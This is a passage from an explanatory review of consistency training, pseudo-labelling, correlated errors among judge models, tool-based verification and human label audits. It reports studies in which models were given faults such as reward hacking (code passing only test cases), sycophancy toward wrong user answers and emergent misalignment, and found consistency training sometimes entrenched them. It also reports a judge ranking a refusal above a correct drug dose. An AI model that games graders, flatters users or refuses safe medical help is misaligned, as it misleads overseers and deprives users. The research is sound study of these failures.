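This evidence is weaker once the analysis accounts for the fact that results from the same model tend to be alike. The 440 combinations of model and concept came from only ten models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig made this adjustment, the standard error of β<sub>2</sub> rose from 0.224 to 0.533. The *p*-value, the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed, rose from less than 0.000001 to 0.036.

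The link also disappeared when the researchers compared only concepts tested on the same model, with β<sub>2</sub> falling to 0.147 (*p* = 0.66). If a model is very consistent about triage and inconsistent about drug interactions, these results give no reason to expect more mistakes on one than on the other. The estimate is imprecise, so a moderate link in either direction is still possible.

A developer who picked the most consistent of these models would therefore have tended to get one that repeated more of the known mistakes. But the study is observational and covers only ten models, so it doesn't show that making a model more consistent causes mistakes. Some other difference in how the companies trained the models could explain both results. The collection of mistakes is also selective, so a model that repeats more of them doesn't necessarily make more mistakes overall.

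Another possible explanation is a tendency to say yes. In most of the tests, a model counts as consistent if it confirms that its work has the requested property. A model that always answers yes would get a perfect score on these tests, even after correcting for chance. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency.

The test with incomplete explanations makes this more plausible. Removing that test from the average substantially weakened the link with medical mistakes, while removing any other test made little difference. A model passes this test by recognising a gap that it deliberately left in an explanation. That skill should help the model avoid incomplete medical advice, so it would be strange if the skill caused more mistakes. A model that habitually says yes would also score high on this test.

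Paleka and colleagues found the opposite pattern in forecasting, especially for the conditional rules, which a model can't satisfy by answering 50% to every question.

### Consistency training on models with known faults

Training a model for consistency and measuring what changes gives stronger evidence than comparing finished models. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, did this at the UK AI Security Institute. They took seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and deliberately gave them one of four faults:

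- *Emergent misalignment*: after learning to give risky financial advice, the model also gave harmful answers on other subjects.
- *Reward hacking*: the model learned to exploit flaws in how people grade a task, for example by writing a program that works only on the test cases.
- *Spurious correlation*: the model learned to treat any mention of "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign that the review was positive.
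- *Sycophancy*: after practising on maths problems where the user's answer was always right, the model also confirmed wrong answers.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Five of them train the faulty model on pseudo-labels made from its own answers. The first takes three answers and keeps the one the model gives the highest probability. The second generates three answers in different ways and uses a separate ranking model to choose one. The third keeps an answer only if it matches the model's answer in another format. In the fourth, the model rewrites its draft. In the fifth, it scores its answer and learns to produce the answer together with the score.

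The other two methods use pairs of prompts. In *bias-augmented consistency training*, which James Chua and colleagues proposed in 2024, one prompt is neutral and the other contains something that might sway the model. For example, the neutral prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, while the other adds that the user thinks it is 14. The model answers the neutral prompt and is then trained to give the same answer to the other prompt. *Activation consistency training*, which Alex Irpan and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains the model to have matching activations, rather than matching answers, on the two prompts.

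The table shows how often each fault appeared before consistency training, how often training reduced it, and the average change in percentage points.

| | Rate before | Runs in which it fell | Five pseudo-label methods | Bias-augmented | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 72% | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reward hacking | 76% | 63% | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | 50% | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
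| Sycophancy | 78% | 25% | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The researchers report 602 runs, although their counts for the four faults add up to 682. Either way, the results for sycophancy are very unlikely to be due to chance, while those for spurious correlations are consistent with training having no overall effect. The changes varied greatly between runs. The average for the pseudo-label methods excludes the largest models.

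The two paired-prompt methods seem to have damaged the models. After training, these models answered only 26–28% of questions correctly on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with about 52% for models trained with the other methods. Guessing would give 25%. Reward hacking may therefore have fallen so much partly because the models could no longer do the tasks well enough to cheat on them.

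### What choosing among answers adds

To find out which part of the process mattered, Africa and Mani trained some models on just one of their own answers to each question, without comparing or choosing answers. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment fell in 80%, about as often as with the consistency methods. Much of the improvement apparently comes from simply training a model on its own answers.

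The results for sycophancy were different. Without selection, it fell by only 0.7 points on average, whereas four of the five pseudo-label methods raised it by 4 to 8 points. Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and choosing answers contributes to the increase. The evidence is limited, because only one method differed significantly from the control in a direct comparison. The method in which the model scores its own answer also raised sycophancy by 6 points, even though the model wrote only one answer to each question in the main experiments and so had nothing to choose from.

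When a separate reward model chose among the answers, sycophancy still rose in 18 of 20 runs, though only by 1.5 points on average. The effect therefore doesn't depend on a model judging its own work.

Africa and Mani worked out that choosing the highest-scoring answer should make a fault more common if the probability of the fault rises with the score, and that choosing from more answers should make it more common still. If the probability falls with the score, choosing this way should make the fault rarer, and if the probability is the same at every score, it should have no effect.

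Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and that 55% of the high-scoring answers and 45% of the low-scoring ones are sycophantic. A single answer is then sycophantic 50% of the time. The highest-scoring of three answers is sycophantic about 54% of the time, because it has a high score unless all three are low, which happens one time in eight.

In the experiments, η usually varied by less than 10 points between the highest and lowest scores, so selection alone can't explain the largest changes, such as the 28-point fall in reward hacking when the separate ranking model chose the answers. Choosing among more answers didn't reliably help, and using a single answer often worked about as well. Africa and Mani attribute most of the changes to differences between the pseudo-labels as a whole and the model's usual answers. But the rise in sycophancy was much smaller, and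 as the example shows, a 10-point difference in η could be enough to produce a rise of about 4 points.

### Stable and brittle faults

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays the same across prompts and samples, and weakens behaviour that varies. A sycophantic model can give almost any user the same confirmation and praise, but reward hacking differs from task to task. For example, a model may repeat the same question to raise a count in one answer and try to guess the test cases in another.

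To test this, they compared the pseudo-labels that two Llama models of different sizes produced for the same prompts. The labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This result fits the explanation but doesn't directly test it, because the comparison measures how much two models differ rather than how stable one model's behaviour is. A stronger test would measure how stable a fault is before training and use that to predict whether the fault will grow.

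Researchers would have to make such a prediction for each model. In all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose, by an average of 23 points, and emergent misalignment fell. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may cheat in a more organised way, which would make their reward hacking more stable. They ran each of these combinations only once, so the reversal needs confirmation.

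The explanation resembles what happens under majority voting, where training reinforces a model's most common answer whether it is right or wrong. Here the repeated error is a way of treating the user, so it can spread to questions outside the training data.

### Why the starting model matters

Irpan and colleagues had reported in 2025 that consistency training reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference between that result and theirs to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary models that usually answered neutral prompts honestly, and trained them to give the same answers when the user expressed an opinion. The models in the later study were already sycophantic, so even their answers to neutral prompts could contain the sycophancy that training was supposed to remove.

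This explanation applies less clearly to the study's own example, because a prompt that asks only for a greatest common divisor contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The damage to the models' general ability may also have contributed, since a model that can't work out the divisor can't correct a user who gets it wrong.

Other results from the study suggest that the starting model matters. The researchers gave the same fault to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the second of which had already learned from human feedback. On average across the five pseudo-label methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base model and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned one. Reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both, so the earlier training did not prevent every change.

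Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training, then testing for faults again. Their test could detect the increase because it asked for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and they gave the judge model the known answer along with each reply.

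## Evidence from outside the loop: independent models, tools and checked labels

The greatest common divisor of two numbers doesn't depend on what a model or its user believes, so it could expose the sycophancy in Africa and Mani's experiment. In general, if an error contradicts none of a model's other labels, only evidence that doesn't contain the same error can reveal it. That evidence can come from another model, a tool such as a Python interpreter, or a person who checks some of the labels.

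### Learning from two views

In 1998, Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed *co-training*, in which two classifiers learn from different information about the same items. *Water from Two Rocks* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the example of predicting whether a start-up will succeed. One classifier uses facts about the company, such as its products, and the other uses a survey of amateur investors.

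The method assumes that the two views are independent given the true answer. For example, among companies that go on to succeed, a misleading survey must not make misleading company facts more likely.

If that holds, the rate of disagreement limits the rate of error. Take only companies with the same outcome, and suppose the company classifier is wrong about a fraction e<sub>1</sub> of them and the survey classifier about a fraction e<sub>2</sub>. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens at the rate

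d = e<sub>1</sub>(1 − e<sub>2</sub>) + e<sub>2</sub>(1 − e<sub>1</sub>)

Subtracting e<sub>1</sub> from both sides gives

d − e<sub>1</sub> = e<sub>2</sub>(1 − 2e<sub>1</sub>)

The right-hand side can't be negative if e<sub>1</sub> is at most ½, so the company classifier is wrong no more often than the two classifiers disagree. The same goes for the survey classifier. With error rates of 10% and 5%, they disagree on 14% of companies, and a developer who sees only the 14% knows that neither error rate is higher.

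Both classifiers have to do better than guessing on the successes and on the failures separately. Two classifiers that always answer "success" never disagree, but are wrong about every failure. McAllester (2018) explains in *Information Theoretic Co-Training* that classical co-training excludes this by also requiring varied predictions. Kong and Schoenebeck instead reward the information that each classifier's predictions carry about the other's. A simple version is the rate at which the two classifiers' answers match when they judge the same company, minus the rate at which they match when the classifiers judge different companies. Two classifiers that always answer "success" score 100% − 100%, or zero. If half of all companies succeed and both classifiers are right 90% of the time, with independent errors, they score 82% − 50%, or 32 points.

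The score stays the same if both classifiers swap "success" and "failure," a problem that Contrast-Consistent Search also has. A deeper problem is the independence assumption, which holds only if the two views have nothing in common except the true answer. If famous founders impress amateur investors and also attract better-known customers, both classifiers can score well by learning to detect fame.

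### Accuracy estimates for judges that err together

The formula from the NELL experiments estimates the accuracy of three methods from how often they agree, and it overestimates accuracy when the methods share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers, and compared the choices with reference labels. Their results can be used to estimate how far off the formula would be for recent models.

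If two judges both have error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, they are both wrong with probability

e² + ρe(1 − e)

On RewardBench, the judges were wrong about 8% of the time on average, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. With these figures, two judges would both be wrong 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. The table's third row applies the formula to three judges with the same averages.

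| | RewardBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one judge | 92% | 71% |
| Average correlation between errors | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy the formula would infer | 97% | 91% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 93% | 68% |

A developer with no reference labels would conclude that the judges were excellent on both tests. Some of the "errors" on PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers human preferences about safety, may be reasonable differences of opinion, but the formula would not reveal those differences either.

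Platanios and colleagues allowed for some dependence in NELL, but they assumed that weak dependence is more likely than strong, which doesn't describe these judges. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tried using Dawid and Skene's 1979 method to set an upper limit on how often two models accept the same false claim. For most pairs of models judging film reviews, the true rate exceeded this limit.

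### How often different models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, whose questions mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would match more often than chance. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses a second model to check the first will miss errors that both models make.

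Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often, but so did accurate models that shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Similarly, among the judges in Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

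Adding more models to a vote therefore adds less evidence than it seems to. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average verdict is about as variable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The three leading judges count as 1.4 on this measure. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) put a panel of nine at 2.2 and found all nine wrong on 5.1% of items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case in the whole test.

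A high effective number doesn't guarantee a better vote, though. Combining six leading judges with five small open ones raised it to 3.8 on RewardBench because the small models' errors were independent. But the small models also made many more errors, and the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three leading judges alone (93.3%).

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model. The best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly. The vote was correct on only 84.3%, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was correct on 98.4% of the questions, so for most of the questions the vote got wrong, some model had given the right answer.

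Shared mistakes also distort a judge's scores for other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, it overrated weaker models because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. Goel and colleagues found that judges grading free-text answers also favoured models that shared their mistakes. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

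Models that differ from each other are still useful when a developer can get them. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The strong model gained more on tasks where the two models in a pair made different mistakes.

### Agreement on a false claim

Two models can share an error without either contradicting itself. Gorbett and colleagues showed models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, each must have accepted a false one. If both accept "larger" and reject "smaller," each is consistent and they agree, but both are wrong. The researchers call this second case a *shared flip*.

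They tested 15 open models and corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. On three datasets, 8–37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. Contradictions alone proved that at least 2–11% were false, and most of the remaining errors produced no contradiction. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the number of shared flips can't be determined from verdicts without gold labels, because reversing which claim in a pair is true turns a shared flip into agreement on the truth without changing any recorded verdict.

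Choosing a model from another family helped only a little. In tests with probes that read the models' activations, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. Another type of probe showed no improvement.

Under the formula for shared errors, making the second model more accurate usually helps more than making it more different from the first. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving each model's error rate reduces it to 4.2%.

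### Votes weighted by a Python program

A Python interpreter didn't learn arithmetic from the web, so it has no reason to repeat a model's miscalculation. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses one to correct the majority votes that the model trains on:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a maths problem.
2. For each answer, a verifier model writes a short Python program to recompute the result. Its instructions are to start from the problem itself and not to assume that the answer is right.
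3. The interpreter runs the program.
4. An answer that matches the program's output counts as five votes, and any other answer counts as one.
5. The result with the most votes becomes the label, and training continues as it would with an ordinary vote.

The researchers found that the majority answer is wrong far more often on harder problems, so the tool should matter most there. The table compares accuracy after training on ordinary votes and on weighted votes.

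| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8% → 20.8% | 48.9% → 50.9% | 73.0% → 74.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3% → 17.1% | 31.3% → 34.2% | 61.6% → 63.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4% → 40.0% | 71.7% → 74.2% | 88.4% → 89.5% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a 5-point gain is one and a half problems, and several of the other gains are no larger than the variation between runs. But all five models in the study improved on all three tests, which would be unlikely by chance. On MATH-500, the first model gained 0.2 points on the easiest problems and 2 points on the hardest.

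Running code accounted for about half of the 5-point gain on AIME. Accuracy reached 18.3% when a verifier of the same size checked the answers without the interpreter, and 20.8% when it used the interpreter. A larger verifier with the interpreter reached 21.7%.

A weight of five worked better than a weight of two or ten. Ignoring every answer that failed the check also did worse, probably because programs sometimes reject right answers. Sixteen answers with the tool gave better results than 64 without it. Accuracy fell when the model could call the interpreter while writing its answers, which were then put to an ordinary vote. The researchers think this mixed mistakes in reasoning with mistakes in using the tool.

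### When the program is wrong

The interpreter runs whatever program it gets. Suppose a problem asks how many positive whole numbers smaller than 60 divide 60 exactly. The answer is 11, but a model that leaves out the condition "smaller than 60" also counts 60 and gets 12. Of its 64 answers, 30 are "12," 14 are "11," and the rest are scattered. The table shows how different verifiers would change the vote.

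| Verifier's programs | Right answers confirmed | Wrong "12"s confirmed | Weighted votes for 11 | Weighted votes for 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | – | – | 14 | 30 |
| Usually follow the problem | 12 of 14 | 3 of 30 | 62 | 42 |
| Print the answer they should check | 14 of 14 | 30 of 30 | 70 | 150 |
| Usually count 60 as well | 0 of 14 | 27 of 30 | 14 | 138 |

A program that copies the answer doesn't change the ratio of votes. One that repeats the misreading does more harm, even if its arithmetic is correct, because the tool then multiplies the votes for the wrong answer, and a lead of about two to one grows to almost ten to one.

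Verifiers sometimes copy the answer they are meant to check. One with only 0.5 billion parameters wrote a program consisting of comments followed by an instruction to print "1," the answer it was checking. Others of its programs didn't run. Average accuracy with this verifier was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for ordinary voting. *T1* reports that small models struggle to verify calculations and facts even after learning from larger verifiers, and recommends filtering answers with a tool before a small model judges them.

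Tools are also no help with preferences that no program can compute.

### How many labels to check by hand

A person can check any kind of label, but only a small number of them. Suppose 5% of a million labels contain the same error. A randomly chosen label has a 0.95 probability of being free of it, so the probability that n random labels are all free of it is 0.95<sup>n</sup>. At n = 59 this falls just below 5%, so checking 59 labels gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

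| Share of labels with the error | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the dataset hardly matters. Fifty-nine checks do as well for a million labels as for ten thousand.

But a single wrong label may look like an accident. To have a 95% chance of seeing the 5% error at least three times, which would suggest a pattern, the developer needs 124 checks. If 59 checks find nothing, it's unlikely that any one error affects more than 5% of the labels, but some labels may still be wrong.

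These figures assume that the checker recognises the error. A checker who notices it half the time needs 119 checks instead of 59, and one who shares the mistake will never find it. The annotators who could barely tell whether a man had written a blog post would be useless as auditors of that task, and a person impressed by length would approve a judge model's preference for long answers. More concrete questions help, such as whether each factual claim in the longer answer is true.

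Rare errors are easier to find by sampling the subjects where they are concentrated. Suppose the judge that penalises any mention of a drug dose makes this mistake on one label in a thousand overall, but on half of the labels for medical questions. The developer would need almost 3,000 random checks across all labels to have a 95% chance of finding the mistake, but five random checks of the medical labels would have a 97% chance.

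### Checking labels that passed every test

If people review only the labels that failed a consistency check, they will miss errors that break no constraint. The failed labels are appealing to review because at least some of them must be wrong.

In the earlier example of 1,000 four-option questions, a model made random errors on some and the same systematic error on 200. About 411 sets of labels failed the check, and none contained the systematic error, so a person who reviewed only those would miss it. A third of the 589 sets that passed contained it, so a person who checked eight of them at random would have a 96% chance of finding a case. Random checks of unanimous votes and of labels on which two models agree can likewise find errors that a review of disagreements would miss.

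Gold labels can help rank the labels that models agree on by how suspicious they are. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the activations of two models to find false claims that both had accepted. Of the 10% of accepted claims it ranked most suspicious, 31–48% were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5–18% of a random sample. On datasets it hadn't trained on, it did only moderately better than guessing. A probe trained to tell true claims from false ones found the shared errors better than the detector did, which suggests using gold labels to train a better judge of truth rather than a special detector of shared errors. Any ranking will miss some kinds of error, so part of the sample should stay random.

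Checked labels can also be wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer, which the test marked wrong, on each of seven questions. Six of those questions either had the wrong answer marked as correct or had more than one correct option. Such cases were rare, but a gold label is worth rechecking when every model disagrees with it.

### Mixing a few gold labels with many pseudo-labels

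Adding a hundred gold labels to the training data may be the least effective way to use them. Suppose 10,000 pseudo-labels include 500 with the same error. If the gold labels are a random sample, only about five will correct that error, so the training data will contain a hundred examples of the wrong rule for every example of the right one. Using the gold labels to identify the wrong rule and then relabeling the 500 would help more.

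Gold labels can also guide a method that otherwise doesn't use them. With about 174 labels, Shafayat and colleagues could choose when to stop training on majority votes. Canavan and colleagues used labels from an easier task to direct a probe towards truth, with mixed success.

Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted labels to choose among four ways of combining ten judges' votes. In their strictest test, this improved the accuracy of the selected labels by 0.12 percentage points, a gain that could be due to chance. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, the procedure chose a simple majority vote every time. A better way of combining votes helps little when the judges make the same mistakes.

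Excluding judges whose errors are correlated could sometimes help, though. Of 319 RewardBench pairs that the majority got wrong, it would have got 104 right without one such group. Identifying such a group requires labels. Overall correlation can be misleading. When the researchers reversed reference labels to imitate a group of judges failing together, the votes looked more independent even though the majority became less accurate.

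A small labelled sample works better for correcting an average. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge against gold labels separately for each model it evaluates. Suppose a judge approves 80% of a model's 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 100 answers, the judge approves 82, but a person finds only 74 correct. The judge is about 8 points too generous, so the model's accuracy is probably nearer 72%. If the judge and the person disagree on 12 of the 100 answers, this estimate is as precise as one from about 170 gold labels alone. The estimate doesn't show which of the 10,000 verdicts are wrong.

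### What each source costs and can reach

The cost of a second model grows with the dataset. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated $0.06 per AI label, so a second opinion on a million labels would cost $60,000. The paper's estimate for a human label was $0.67, so 59 human checks would cost about $40. Experts charge far more, but even at $50 a label the audit would cost less than $3,000. The audit can show that an error is common, whereas a second model or a tool can flag individual labels across the whole set. A tool's running costs are also moderate, although someone or something has to write a program for each answer.

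The table shows which sources could expose some of the errors from earlier sections.

| Error | Another model | A tool | A person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip in a long calculation | Often | Yes, if the program is right | Yes, but slowly |
| Sydney as the capital of Australia | Yes, unless it has the same misconception | Yes, with a reliable database | Yes, if they know or look it up |
| "Descending" read as lowest first | Yes, if it reads the request correctly | Only if the program's author reads the request correctly | Yes |
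| A refusal ranked above the correct drug dose | Only if it judges harm differently | No, because it can check the dose but not the ranking | Yes, if they know the dose is safe |

A second model trained to be cautious might approve the refusal for the same reason the first did. A database could confirm that the dose in the rejected answer was correct, but the judge would still count that answer as harmful. A pharmacist who read the answers would probably notice the problem, but only if the developer included labels that had passed every automatic check in the review.
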